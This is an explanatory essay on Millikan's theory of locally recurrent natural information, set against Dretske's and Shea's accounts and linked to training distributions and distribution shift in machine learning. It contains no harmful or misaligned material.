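# Millikan's locally recurrent natural information and the training distribution as its domain

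## What is natural information, and why did Millikan want a local version?

Natural information is the information one state of affairs carries about another because of how the world connects them, whether or not anybody notices. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in the woods, and a star's light carries information about the star's chemistry. Philosophers of mind took up the notion to try to explain how a physical brain comes to have thoughts about other things. In *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, Ruth Garrett Millikan (2000) argued that much of the natural information animals depend on is local. A sign carries local information only within its domain, a region or class of cases where the sign and what it signifies keep occurring together for a reason.

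A similar question arises for artificial neural networks, which learn from one body of data and are then applied to another. An internal state of a network may correlate with the presence of cats throughout the training data, but it is not obvious what that state indicates in other data.

A natural sign is a state of affairs that indicates another without having been made for that purpose. The paper *Information without truth* contrasts the spots of a child with measles with three rings on the bell of a bus. The spots indicate measles through a physical correlation, whereas the rings mean that the bus is full because of a convention. If a conductor rings three times on a half-empty bus, the signal is false. The spots can't be false in this way, because if the child turns out to have scarlet fever, they never carried the information that it was measles, and the mistake was made by whoever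 drew that conclusion. A sign like the bell has intentional content, which is what the sign is supposed to correspond to but may fail to correspond to.

Millikan treats it as common ground that natural information cannot be false. The puzzle is then how creatures that start with such information end up with beliefs that can be false. Dretske and Millikan both hold that a sign of something requires the thing to be so. According to Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini have since rejected this rule because they think it gets in the way of understanding how cognitive scientists and computer scientists use the concept.

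### Dretske's definition

Fred Dretske published the most influential theory of natural information in 1981, in the book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates its central definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F exactly when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is an object, F is a property it may have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left if, given its reading, the probability that there is petrol left is 1. The second condition excludes cases where k alone already settles the matter, because r then adds nothing. Background knowledge can also increase the information a signal carries. For a player who knows that an opponent's knight must be on one of two squares because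 the opponent's own pieces block the others, the news that it is not on one carries the information that it is on the other.

Dretske based his account of natural information on the mathematical theory of communication, which measures amounts of information. For example, a throw of a fair die generates log₂ 6 bits, or about 2.6, whichever face comes up. But Dretske wanted to specify the content of a particular signal, which could be stated in a sentence.

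Dretske's probability of 1 requires a lawful regularity that rules out r's occurring when s is not F. In a footnote to the 1981 book, which Millikan quotes, he sets aside the reading on which this probability is a matter of frequency. If two things always occur together only by luck, neither carries information about the other. Dretske's example is a pair of rooms that both happen to be at 72°F. The thermometer in the first room carries information about that room only, because it would have shown a different temperature had that room been colder, while the second room's temperature doesn't affect it.

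Any real instrument can fail. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could interfere. If the calculation included all these possibilities, no probability would ever reach 1 and no signal would carry information. Dretske therefore takes certain stable background conditions as given, calls them the channel conditions, and sets the probability of their varying at 0. He concedes that deciding what is stable enough to count is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. He thinks our ordinary notion of knowledge is loose in the same way, so a theory that explains knowledge in terms of information should be too.

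### Why Dretske insists on a probability of 1

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. One is that with a lower threshold, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G without carrying the information that s is both. If 0.9 were enough, for example, a signal could give a probability of 0.91 that s is F and 0.91 that s is G, while the probability that s is both was below 0.9.

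The next reason is Dretske's xerox principle, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. The name reflects the fact that a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. Without this principle, a listener could not learn from a sound that someone is pressing the doorbell by learning that the bell is ringing. If each link has a probability of 0.91, the probability across two links can fall to about 0.83, and across ten it can fall to about 0.39 if later links never correct an earlier error.

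Dretske's last reason concerns knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones cannot know, just from the make-up of the bag, that the ball is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say they have the information that it is red either. Similarly, someone with a ticket in a fair lottery of a million tickets has excellent grounds for expecting to lose, but does not know it before the draw. Since Dretske defines perceptual knowledge as belief caused by information, a lower threshold would make knowledge too easy to acquire.

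The philosopher of science Patrick Suppes was not persuaded. In *Probability and information*, he pointed out that no Geiger counter in a serious experiment is perfectly efficient. Physicists expect false alarms and misses, and it would be absurd to conclude that the experiment conveyed no information. He also accepted that information decays along a chain, because copying in the real world introduces errors and people allow for them. This seems a fair answer to Dretske's first two reasons. They count against setting a cut-off below 1, but Suppes thought information could be partial and proposed no cut-off. The argument from knowledge is harder to answer, because anyone who gives up the probability of 1 needs a separate account of how knowledge differs from a belief that is merely likely to be true.

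### Millikan's objection

Millikan objects to more than the rarity of perfect correlations. She first asks what reference class the probability in Dretske's definition ranges over. For a fuel gauge that points to the half mark, the class has to be the readings that reach the driver under the same channel conditions. It cannot be all gauges pointing to the half mark, because some are broken or badly calibrated, and no law of nature forbids that. But with the class restricted this way, it doesn't matter how often those conditions hold. A gauge that points to a quarter whenever the tank is half full carries, through its own channel, the information that the tank is half full. It therefore meets Dretske's definition even though it will mislead nearly everyone who looks at it.

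Information of this sort, which Millikan labels informationL (for "law"), is everywhere, but it is hard to use. A signal that makes up only part of the world cannot also carry the information that its own channel conditions hold. The animal therefore receives something like a message in cipher, and the cipher may change from one occasion to the next. Light from a puddle in the woods carries information about the trees above, but a creature can use it only if it can read the light as a reflection. A Canada goose on Millikan's campus failed to recognize its reflection in a basement window and spent an afternoon performing a mating dance to it.

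The psychologist James J. Gibson and his followers argued that, in an animal's normal surroundings, complex regularities in the light and sound around it always accompany the same features of the environment. Millikan accepts that there is some information of this kind, or very close to it, and regards it as the foundation of the rest of perception.

The strict definition excludes too much, however. A mouse needs to know when a hawk is overhead, and no law of nature applies only to hawks. Laws govern the properties that hawks have, such as their shape and the way they reflect light, and other things could have those properties too. Millikan thinks we cannot solve this by defining a hawk as whatever has a certain list of properties, because members of a biological kind belong together through their common history and need not share any fixed list. The problem is plainer for individuals. There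 are no laws about Tommy, so under the strict definition no signal could carry the information that it is Tommy who has the measles. Yet even quite primitive animals often recognise particular members of their own species and keep track of them.

Dretske's own examples depart from his definition in the same way. In a later book, *Explaining Behavior*, he says that a ringing doorbell, one of his favourite examples, indicates a person at the door partly because animals do not regularly press doorbells, and he admits that this is no law of physics. He also holds that quail tracks do not indicate quail if pheasants in the same woods leave identical tracks, so what the tracks indicate depends on which birds live there. He asks for some condition, "lawful or otherwise", that explains why the correlation persists. Millikan replies that a frequency with an explanation is still a frequency. Andrea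 Scarantino adds that children ring doorbells and run away often enough to bring the probability that someone is at the door when the bell rings below 1, even if one grants Dretske all the channel conditions he asks for, including the absence of a demon pressing the button.

If natural information depends on frequencies, its definition must specify where to count them. Millikan illustrates the difficulty with pigeons. If laboratory-trained pigeons in one neighbourhood start pressing doorbells, how far away must another neighbourhood be for its doorbells still to indicate people? Do spots mean measles if smallpox, now extinct, once caused similar spots and might do so again? Dretske could restore the probability of 1 by adding the absence of pigeons to his channel conditions, but that absence is a fact about a particular street at a particular time, so his definition would in effect become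 local. Kiritani (2008), in *Proper Names and Local Information*, similarly says that Dretske left it unclear which instances of a sign make up the correlation, and that Millikan proposes to let repetition within a local domain settle it.

*Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a summary of her position, reports a further argument she was making by 2004, that no animal could learn about anything by perceiving signs of it if signs had to meet the standard of probability 1 under natural law. She wanted a concept that would explain how animals learn from the tracks, calls and colours around them. For that purpose a correlation can be imperfect, provided that something sustains it where the animal lives. She called her first version of the idea, in 2000, informationC (for "correlation"), and the signs in her 2004 version locally recurrent natural signs. Stegmann notes that she later distanced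 herself from local information, partly because the problem of reference classes persisted.

### Things a creature cannot tell apart

The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew out a consequence of the strict definition in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), which concerns informational semantics, the family of theories that derive what a thought is about from the natural information that mental states carry. Fodor argued that, on such a theory, a creature that necessarily cannot distinguish Xs from Ys cannot have a concept that applies to Xs and not to Ys.

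Suppose that Xs and Ys both put the creature into an internal state R, by the same route. The probability of an X, given R, is then less than 1, but the probability of an X or a Y, given R, may well be 1. So R carries the information that there is an X or a Y, and never the information that there is an X. If the concept gets its content from this information, it covers both Xs and Ys.

Millikan agrees that this follows from Dretske's definition and counts it against basing a theory of thought on that definition. She argues that someone who grew up among gray squirrels is thinking of gray squirrels, even if they could not tell one from an Australian tree possum that a neighbour let loose. The possibility that Martians might land with a herd of perfect imitation cows does not make anyone's concept of a cow indeterminate either. Millikan also describes a tortoise that heads for anything green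 on the desert horizon. Green goes with edible plants there, though the nutrients do not produce the green light. If only lawful information counted, the tortoise could represent greenness but not food. People at a dinner table could not represent food either, because human food as such does not figure in any causal laws.

The softer notion drops the demand that led to Fodor's result. An internal state can correlate with squirrels well enough to be useful, even if lookalikes are possible. But correlation alone cannot single out squirrels, because any state that correlates with squirrels occurs at least as often with the wider class of squirrels or possums. Millikan uses history to settle the content. It depends on what the state had to correspond to when the mechanisms that produce and use it were succeeding, and when selection or learning was shaping those mechanisms because of their success.

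### Training distributions, features and shifts

In machine learning, engineers might train an image classifier by collecting photographs of cats and dogs, labeling each one, and adjusting a neural network until its outputs match the labels. They treat the labeled photographs as samples from a probability distribution P(x, y), called the training distribution, where x is an image and y is its label. This distribution specifies how often each kind of image occurs and how often each label goes with it.

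A feature is a neuron, a direction in the space of neuron activations, or some other variable inside the network whose activation varies with the input. For example, one feature might activate in response to pointed ears. Statisticians often use the word for the inputs themselves.

Features can depend on correlations that hold in the training data but in few other places. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game rendering engine. The engine drew every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector learned to detect that texture. It worked very well on new images from the engine but failed badly in a real car.

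A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the data that the model meets later. Dive into Deep Learning sorts shifts by which probability changes:

- In covariate shift, the distribution of images P(x) changes, while P(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. The network learns from photographs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat.
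- In concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes, because the labels have come to mean something else. The chapter's everyday case is the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States. Its extreme case leaves every image as it was and swaps the words "cat" and "dog", and no quantity of unlabelled images would reveal that this had happened.
- In label shift, the proportions of the labels P(y) change, while P(x | y), the range of images that each kind of animal gives rise to, stays the same. The classifier might move from a balanced collection of photographs to an animal shelter that houses mostly dogs.

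Label shift alone can change how strongly a feature correlates with a category. For example, suppose the pointed-ear feature is active for 90% of cats and 10% of dogs. If half the training images are of cats, the probability that an animal is a cat when the feature is active is 0.9. If the same network is used in a shelter where the animals look the same as in training but there are nine dogs to every cat, the feature is active for as many dogs as cats (0.9 × 0.1 against 0.1 × 0.9), and the probability drops to 0.5.

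## How does Millikan define locally recurrent natural information?

A bird track can lose its value as a sign much as the pointed-ear feature does in a shelter full of dogs. In one wood, quail make nearly all the tracks of a certain shape, but in the next wood, pheasants make tracks that look exactly the same. Millikan thinks the tracks are signs of quail in the first wood and of pheasants in the second.

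Millikan worked this out in *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), which is based on the Jean Nicod Lectures she gave in Paris in 2002. She calls such tracks locally recurrent natural signs and says they carry local natural information. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, she renames Dretske's notion "context free natural information" to mark the contrast.

Chapters 3 and 4 of the book together yield the following definition. A token a, of type A, is a locally recurrent natural sign of b, of type B, when:

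- a and b are both whole states of affairs, and not just objects or properties;
- As and Bs keep occurring together within some domain, though perhaps not every time;
- something explains why they keep occurring together there;
- b really obtains, and a goes with b for the same reason that As generally go with Bs in that domain.

### States of affairs and sign families

For Millikan, the sign is that there is a fresh track of this shape at this spot, not the track itself, which is an object. It signifies that a quail walked over this spot a short while ago. Dorit Bar-On applies the same point to the weather in *Ruth Millikan/Beyond Concepts*, a set of reading notes on a later book, lightly edited by Millikan. Strictly speaking, the correlation is between black clouds appearing at a certain time and place and rain falling there soon afterwards, not between black clouds and rain. Without the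 times and places there would be nothing to count, since there are always black clouds somewhere and it is always raining somewhere.

The lecture notes call this "no small move", because philosophers disagree about what a state of affairs is. But they also suggest that Millikan can avoid most of that dispute, because she only has to specify enough about a state of affairs to describe how it correlates with another.

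States of affairs have parts that can vary, and this allows signs to form families. If the track lies ten metres further north, then the quail walked ten metres further north. Millikan calls this the productivity of natural signs, and her standard example is a petrol gauge. Write x for the needle's position as a fraction of the full scale. Every sign in the family then follows one rule:

the needle in car c stands at x at time t → the tank of car c is x full at time t.

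A driver who has only seen a fuel gauge's needle at full, half and a quarter can still read it at three-eighths, and can read the gauge in a hired car. The driver may never have encountered the pairing of three-eighths on the gauge with a tank three-eighths full, but the rule relating needle position to fuel level recurs.

In *Beyond Concepts* (2017), Millikan sorts the variable parts of signs by how they map onto what they signify. Some parts, which she calls selfsigns, stand for themselves. For example, the time at which the needle stands at x is also the time at which the tank is x full. Other parts stand for something in a fixed relation to them, as when a sign signifies an event a certain number of days later. The needle's position is what she calls an isosign, because a range of positions maps onto a range of quantities of a different sort, just as the heights of the bars on a chart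 map onto a company's monthly profits. The remaining parts are names. On a map, a red line may stand for a motorway and a yellow line for a lane, but no general rule links the colour to the road. Someone who knows what red and yellow mean cannot work out from them what green means, so families whose variable parts are names do not extend to new cases as the gauge does.

A sign can vary in several respects at once, as the sound of a dog's bark may vary with the dog's size, age, distance, direction and mood. A sign can also belong to more than one family, depending on which aspects we hold fixed. If we hold the shape of a quail track fixed and vary its position, the family consists of quail tracks in different places. If we also vary the shape, it becomes the wider family of animal tracks.

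The gauge that points to a quarter whenever the tank is half full does not belong to the family of ordinary gauges. But if it has done this for years, its readings follow their own rule within that one car. They seem to satisfy Millikan's definition there, and the owner could learn to read them.

### Recurrence within a domain

Suppose that two neighbouring woods each contain 100 tracks of the relevant shape. (All the numbers for the woods are invented.) Quail made 95 of the tracks in the east wood and 5 in the west wood, and pheasants made the rest. The frequency with which a track goes with a quail is therefore 0.95 in the east and 0.05 in the west. If we count the two woods together, quail made 100 of the 200 tracks, so the frequency is 0.5. A track is then no more likely to be a quail's than a pheasant's, so it is no longer a sign of quail, even though the birds and tracks are the same.

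Stegmann points out that "correlation" can mean two things here, and that Millikan does not say in her 2004 account which one she intends. The first is the degree of coincidence, which is how often an A is accompanied by a B, or P(B | A). The second is probability-raising, which requires that Bs be more common where there is an A than where there is not, or P(B | A) > P(B | not-A). A correlation in the first sense need not be one in the second. If Bs accompany 20% of As and are equally common where there are no As, the degree of coincidence is 0.2, but an A does not raise the probability of a B.

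Animals appear to be sensitive to this comparison. Stegmann cites the psychologist Robert Rescorla, who played tones to rats and gave them electric shocks. When a shock followed 40% of the tones and never came without one, the rats formed the strongest association they were capable of. At 20%, the association was almost as strong. But when the chance of a shock was 20% both with and without the tone, the rats hardly learned to connect the two. Millikan says that the notion of a natural sign is "at root an epistemic notion", meaning that one can learn about the signified from the sign. Stegmann therefore thinks it would suit her approach to require that a sign raise the probability of what it signifies.

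The choice affects what happens when the woods merge. A patch of ground with a track on it is still far more likely to have had a quail on it than a bare patch, so the track still raises the probability that a quail passed. But the track's shape can no longer be used to tell quail from pheasants. If one of the two birds walked there, the probability that it was a quail is 0.5 whether or not one examines the shape.

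In 2004, Millikan says that a correlation must be strong enough to have actually influenced how some creature uses the sign, through natural selection or learning. Stegmann points out that the past tense requires this influence to have already happened. On this wording, tracks in a remote wood that no animal has ever followed are not yet local signs of anything, however regularly quail make them. Natural information would then be a relation between a sign, what it signifies and a user with the right history. This is a large departure from the usual idea that the information is already in the world for animals to use.

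### Recurrence for a reason

Nick Trakakis, in a 2005 review of Millikan's 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning*, explains that there has to be a reason why the correlation persists over time or recurs elsewhere. In the east wood, the reason might be that a quail's foot leaves a track of this shape and that the undergrowth suits quail better than pheasants. Millikan treats such a reason as the "primary criterion" for a locally recurrent sign in *Tracking the Domains of Conventional Signs*, a later chapter of the book.

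Kiritani reads Millikan's definition in *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000) as requiring a recurring kind of causal connection between each sign and what it represents. In Millikan's 2004 account, a causal connection is sufficient but no longer necessary, because two separate courses of events can also run in parallel for a reason.

### Why only some of the tracks are signs

The definition also requires each individual sign to correspond to what it signifies, and not just by luck. Of the 100 tracks in the east wood, the 95 made by quail are signs of quail. The 5 made by pheasants are not, even though nobody could tell them from the others. They are not false signs either, so Millikan keeps the rule that natural information cannot be false. If a prankster presses a plaster foot into the mud where a quail really did walk that morning, the mark is not a sign of a quail, because it corresponds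 to one only by luck.

Trakakis quotes the passage that explains the purpose of this demand. A sign lets a thinker use knowledge of one thing to reach a belief about another that is true because the inference follows a real dependency in nature. A walker who concludes from one of the 95 tracks that a quail has passed has learned something, while one who draws the same conclusion from the plaster foot is right by accident.

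Stegmann objects that this undermines the idea that an imperfect correlation can be enough for information. All 100 tracks belong to the type that correlates with quail. If belonging to that type gives a track its information, all 100 should carry it. If only 95 do, something other than the correlation must be responsible.

The objection is right that correlation alone does not make a track a sign on Millikan's account. But the correlation explains how a fox could have come to follow such tracks, while the connection between a given track and a given bird explains why the fox finds a quail when it does. A more awkward consequence is that the fox behaves exactly the same way towards all 100 tracks, so no difference between the 95 and the 5 can be guiding it at any moment.

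Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), attacks the same demand in Millikan's later work. He imagines a patient who has a 0.1 probability of having each of three diseases: dengue, measles and flu. Given that the patient has a fever, the probability of measles rises to 0.99 and that of flu to 0.1001, while that of dengue falls to 0.0001. He takes Millikan to require only that a non-accidental pattern relates the sign to the signified and that the signified exists. Fever would then be a sign of whichever disease the patient has, regardless of the size or even the direction of the correlation.

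The dengue case seems to depend on leaving out part of Millikan's account. A fever that makes dengue a thousand times less likely does not recur with dengue in the required sense, so this patient's fever does not belong to a recurring pairing. The flu case is harder to dismiss. If flu caused the fever in the usual way, Millikan has to say that the fever is a sign of flu, although a doctor could learn almost nothing about flu from it. She accepts this, and writes that fever is sometimes a sign of measles and sometimes a sign of flu.

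Scarantino prefers to let a signal carry information about probabilities. On his view, all 100 tracks in the east wood, including the 5 that pheasants made, would carry the information that a quail has very probably passed. This also avoids false information, and tracks that a fox treats alike would carry the same information. But the information that a quail has probably passed does not explain why the fox catches a quail on one occasion and fails on another, and Millikan wants a sign's connection with its signified to explain this.

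### Chains of signs

One natural sign can be a sign of another, which Millikan calls embedding. A pattern on a walker's retina is a sign of a track, and the track is a sign of a quail. Trakakis gives the example of a photograph of the tracks, which is a sign of a sign of quail. The lecture notes mention geese, whose appearance in the sky is a sign that they are flying south, which is in turn a sign that winter is coming.

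A chain holds only where all of its links hold. Suppose that 98 out of 100 retinal patterns of a certain kind come from tracks of the relevant shape, and that the other 2 come from shadows. That link may be equally good in any well-lit wood. Whether the pattern is also a sign of quail depends on the wood:

- In the east wood, about 93 out of 100 patterns lead back to a quail (0.98 × 0.95).
- In the west wood, about 5 out of 100 do (0.98 × 0.05).

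The walker's eyes work equally well in both places. Only the last link has failed.

The frequency drops a little with each link, as Suppes expected. But if this particular pattern comes from this track in the usual way, and this track comes from a quail in the usual way, then the pattern is a sign of that quail, no matter how many further links there are. Dretske's xerox principle therefore appears to survive in Millikan's account for individual signs inside the domain, even though she gives up the probability of 1 he based it on.

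Language can add further links. In *Tracking the Domains of Conventional Signs*, Millikan argues that a sentence that is true, and has come to be true in the normal way, is a locally recurrent natural sign. One speaker may say that there are quail in the wood after seeing the birds, and another after hearing them. The causal routes differ, but there is still a reason the same words keep coinciding with the same kind of fact among these speakers. If a speaker lies or is confused, the words still have intentional content, but they are not a natural sign of what they describe.

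### The reply to Shea in 2007

The philosopher Nicholas Shea offered a more exact version of the idea in 2007, as part of an argument about whether natural information helps to fix the content of representations. By his definition, R carries the correlational information that condition C obtains when, for a common natural reason within some domain D of space and time,

chance(C | R occurs) > chance(C | R does not occur).

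Shea's account takes correlation to mean probability-raising. It also drops the requirement that the correlation has already influenced some user, so the tracks in the remote wood would carry information. Shea does not require C to obtain on each occasion, and he accepts that a pheasant's track in the east wood is an instance of a type that carries correlational information about quail. Stegmann reports that Shea thought he was spelling out Millikan's own notion.

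In her reply, Millikan admitted that chapters 3 and 4 of *Varieties of Meaning* had stated her position "only in a confusing way", and argued that simple representational systems depend on locally recurrent information, not on Shea's correlational kind. She objected that his definition leaves D open and so does not pick out anything definite. She had raised much the same difficulty about where to count for Dretske.

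The complaint also applies to Millikan's own earlier wording if it requires only that a correlation hold within some domain. She kept the notion of local information in the reply, but she could no longer rely on the word "local" to specify where to stop counting.

### Patterns and affordances in 2013

Six years later, in the chapter *Natural information, intentional signs and animal communication*, Millikan proposed that the relevant class consists of the cases that the animal or its species has sampled. If a fox has hunted only in the east wood, cases in the west wood don't count.

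Millikan acknowledges a drawback of her proposal, which is that something is a sign only relative to an animal that could use it, as with food or shelter. Psychologists call such things affordances. Grass is food for a horse but not for a cat. Similarly, a track could be a sign of quail for one fox but not for another that has hunted in both woods. Millikan thus gave up Dretske's idea that natural information is an objective commodity that exists independently of anyone who might use it. However, it is an objective fact that grass nourishes horses, and Scarantino argues that signs can be objective in this relative way too.

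The 2013 chapter also loosened the requirement of recurrence, because some signs seem to occur only once. The fizzing of a home-made bomb is a sign that it is about to explode, although nobody has made a bomb like it before. Suzy's mitten on the path to the side door is a sign that she is home from school, although she has never dropped it there before. Since a correlation needs many repetitions, Millikan replaced it with the broader notion of a pattern that repeats for a reason. An ordinary correlation is a very small pattern that repeats many times. A large, detailed pattern might repeat only once, and the more detailed it is, the less likely it is that the match is an accident. For example, if two manuscripts contain the same unusual page word for word, that one match is enough to suggest a common source.

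Scarantino replies that single cases are a problem only for someone who identifies probability with frequency. He instead treats probability as the degree of belief that a body of evidence supports. Finding the mitten then gives someone better grounds for thinking that Suzy is home, so the mitten and her presence count as correlated even if nothing of the kind has happened before. This handles the mitten well but fits less well with Millikan's wish to explain how simple animals get by. It makes the correlation a relation between propositions, which leaves open how a bacterium could exploit it.

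### Infosigns in 2017

*Beyond Concepts* introduces the word "infosign" for anything that carries natural information, including tracks, rashes, and also true sentences and accurate maps, if they are true or accurate for the reason that such signs generally are. According to Bar-On, an infosign is one member of a pair that exemplifies a non-accidental correlation between signs and states of affairs, where all the signs in the family correspond to what they signify by the same projection rules, such as the rule for the petrol gauge. Millikan treated sign families as a feature of natural signs in 2004, but now makes them part of what it is to be a sign.

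Two infosigns can look alike but signify different things. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of black clouds, which are infosigns of rain when rain follows and of snow when snow follows. What a particular sign signifies depends on the family it belongs to, which may not be clear from its appearance.

In the book, Millikan returns to imperfect correlations and now describes them in terms of probability-raising, meaning that one kind of state of affairs must be more probable given the other. This removes the ambiguity that Stegmann found in her earlier work. Millikan still requires that the signified exist and that the pairing hold for the same reason as the wider correlation, so she still disagrees with Shea about the pheasants' tracks.

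An infosign also has what Millikan calls strength, which is how closely the appearance goes with the family. Bar-On describes it as the strength of the correlation within the cases the animal relies on when it interprets the sign. A bark from a house is a strong sign of a dog, whereas a bark on the plains of New Mexico is a strong sign of a coyote. For the fox that hunts only in the east wood, a track is a sign of quail with a strength of 0.95. For a fox that hunts equally in both woods and treats them as one, the strength is 0.5. The same track can therefore be a strong sign for one animal and a weak sign for another, even if a quail made it. Similarly, the flu patient's fever can be a sign of flu, but a very weak one for any doctor who has to rely on fevers in general.

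Several signs together can be stronger than one. If different birds independently left three tracks in the east wood, the probability that none came from a quail is only about 1 in 8,000 (0.05³). But this depends on the animal staying within the right class. For a fox that is equally likely to be in either wood and cannot tell which, the probability is about 43%, because all three tracks are in the same wood, so if one is not a quail's, the others probably aren't either.

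Millikan no longer sets a minimum strength for a sign. A very weak sign can be worth acting on if ignoring it would be harmful enough. Suppose that only 1 rustle in 50 means a fox is near, that running away uses 1 unit of a rabbit's energy, and that being caught is as bad as losing 1,000 units. Running then saves the rabbit an average of 20 units per rustle (0.02 × 1,000) and uses only 1. Running would still be worthwhile if only 1 rustle in 500 meant a fox.

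In 2004 Millikan required a correlation to be strong enough to have already influenced some user, but in 2017 she defined a sign as something that *can* serve as one. Bar-On presents the later definition as a compromise between Dretske, for whom information needs no interpreter, and the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom every sign involves an interpretation. Under this definition, an animal can discover a sign that no animal has used before, provided that it lives where the correlation holds and can recognise the sign, collect enough examples and find the limits of the relevant class. The tracks in the remote wood are therefore signs for any fox that could learn to use them, even if none has yet.

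Suzy's mitten and the bomb become indirect infosigns, which an animal or person can read by combining several correlations. Bluster, who made the bomb, has never heard this kind of bomb fizz, but he has worked out from what he knows of its parts that it would fizz just before exploding. If people made many such bombs and watched them go off, the fizzing could become a direct infosign of an explosion.

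The 2017 version no longer sets a definite boundary around natural information, which for humans is an open and pragmatic notion. A bacterium's senses and habitat limit which correlations it could use. Humans can pool observations across centuries and combine correlations as Bluster did, and Bar-On reports Millikan's conclusion that there is no way to determine in advance which correlations might serve them as signs.

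## What makes a correlation hold for a reason, and what picks out the domain?

The strength of a correlation depends on which cases we count. A bark heard at night from a house at the edge of a New Mexico town belongs to the class of barks from houses, nearly all of which come from dogs. It also belongs to the class of nighttime barks in that county, many of which come from coyotes, and to many other classes. The proportion of barks that come from dogs varies from class to class, and the reference class problem is that nothing about the bark itself shows which class to use.

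It is even possible to draw a class that makes almost any correlation perfect. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin every morning for 360 days and that it rains on 90 of them. On average, heads comes up on 45 of the wet days and 135 of the dry ones, so the coin says nothing about the weather. But if we count only the 45 wet days with heads and the 135 dry days with tails, then

P(rain | heads) = 1 and P(rain | tails) = 0.

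The same trick works for any A and B that have occurred together at least once. We keep the As that came with Bs and the not-As that came without them, and throw out the rest. If a correlation only had to hold within some class or other, nearly everything would be a sign of nearly everything else.

Millikan requires the correlation to continue for a reason, and this excludes the coin because nothing will make heads go with rain tomorrow. The requirement doesn't settle which domain to use for the bark, because there is a reason both why barks from houses usually come from dogs and why dogs make only some of the barks in the county.

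### The paths of the animals that use a sign

In *Natural Signs*, Millikan (2012) proposed her idea of signs as affordances to solve the reference class problem, and she develops the idea in *Beyond Concepts*. According to Bar-On, the correlation behind a sign must lie on the paths that the animals that discover and use it take through space and time.

This gives an answer to Millikan's earlier puzzle about pigeons that press doorbells. If the pigeons live in a town that a listener never visits, they don't affect what a doorbell indicates to that listener. The smallpox case is less clear because it depends on whose path we consider. A doctor who began practising after smallpox died out will never see a case, so spots can be a strong sign of measles for that doctor. But smallpox is on the path of a society with centuries of medical records. Being a sign is relative to an animal, a species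 or a society, so how strongly the same spots indicate measles can differ between the doctor and the society.

A path can also run through places where the correlation differs. Suppose a cat hears as many barks in town as on the plains, and that dogs make 98% of the barks in town but only 10% of those on the plains. (These numbers are invented.) A cat that treats all barks alike, like the fox that hunts in both woods, has to rely on the overall figure of 54%. But a cat that notices whether there are houses nearby can use the separate figure for each place. The relevant class therefore depends on what the cat can tell apart as well as on where it goes.

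The differences the cat notices already exist in the world, which Millikan thinks is "clumpy". A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with rabbits and Gothic cathedrals. Each clump has properties that are common among its members and uncommon elsewhere, so one can recognise a new member and expect it to resemble the others. Millikan calls a clump a real kind if there is a reason for the clustering. In *Unicepts*, Millikan (2025) writes that the boundaries of these kinds determine how far reliable inductions can extend. Some kinds fade into one another, though, so a domain need not have a sharp edge.

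### Does this make information depend on the interpreter?

Millikan compares signs with food, and an animal's cognitive system with its digestive system. Stegmann describes, for another purpose, learning experiments that show how much cognitive systems can differ. Quails that drank blue water and then received a mild poison learned to avoid blue water, but quails that drank flavoured, colourless water before the poison did not learn to avoid the flavour. Rats readily connect sweetened water with illness, but do not readily connect a noise or flashing lights with it. A correlation between flavour and poison could therefore be useful to a rat but useless to a quail drinking from the same pool.

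This dependence does not make information a matter of opinion, any more than it is a matter of opinion that grass nourishes horses. An animal can be wrong about what is a sign for it, just as it can eat something that makes it ill.

A defender of Dretske might accept all this and still say that the rat and the quail differ only in what information they can get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* similarly distinguishes whether one part of the environment carries information about another, which depends on regularities in the environment, from getting that information, which depends on the ability to recognise those regularities and the connections between them. Millikan can reply that, without a user, nothing selects one strength for the correlation between barks and dogs. But her opponent could list the strengths, one for each class, and treat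 them all as facts about the world.

Millikan's proposal also has a drawback. If a sign is something an animal can learn from, it explains very little to say that the cat learns from barks because they are signs, just as it explains very little to say that horses thrive on grass because it is food for them. A useful explanation would describe the chemistry of grass and the horse's gut or, for the cat, how often barks come from dogs and what keeps that frequency stable.

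### Shea's definition

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines a kind of information that leaves the user out. Shea begins with a very weak notion, on which an item a in state F carries correlational information about an item b being in state G whenever

P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb).

These are objective probabilities, such as propensities or frequencies with laws behind them. But an animal learns from some cases and acts on others, and a correlation can extend from the first to the second by accident. Shea imagines a shade of green, green-123, that is a sign of harmful bacteria when it occurs on meat. Someone who falls ill after eating such meat starts avoiding everything of that colour, including some vegetables. Green-123 in leaves happens to be a sign of a toxin that plants produce to deter herbivores, so the person is right to avoid the leaves, but only by luck.

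Shea therefore defines *exploitable* correlational information. An item a in state F carries it about b being in state G if and only if, for some regions D and D′, whenever a lies in D and b lies in D′, one of these holds:

- P(Gb | Fa) > P(Gb) for a univocal reason;
- P(Gb | Fa) < P(Gb) for a univocal reason.

"Univocal" means that a single reason accounts for the correlation throughout. Having two regions allows the sign and what it signifies to be in different places or at different times. A region is usually a stretch of space and time, but it can be any set of cases, and it can be very small. Shea gives the example of a girl, Anya, whose facial expression may predict her behaviour only while she is an adolescent. The direction of the correlation must be the same throughout a region, because a state that raised the probability in some parts and lowered it in others would be no use to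 anyone who couldn't tell the parts apart.

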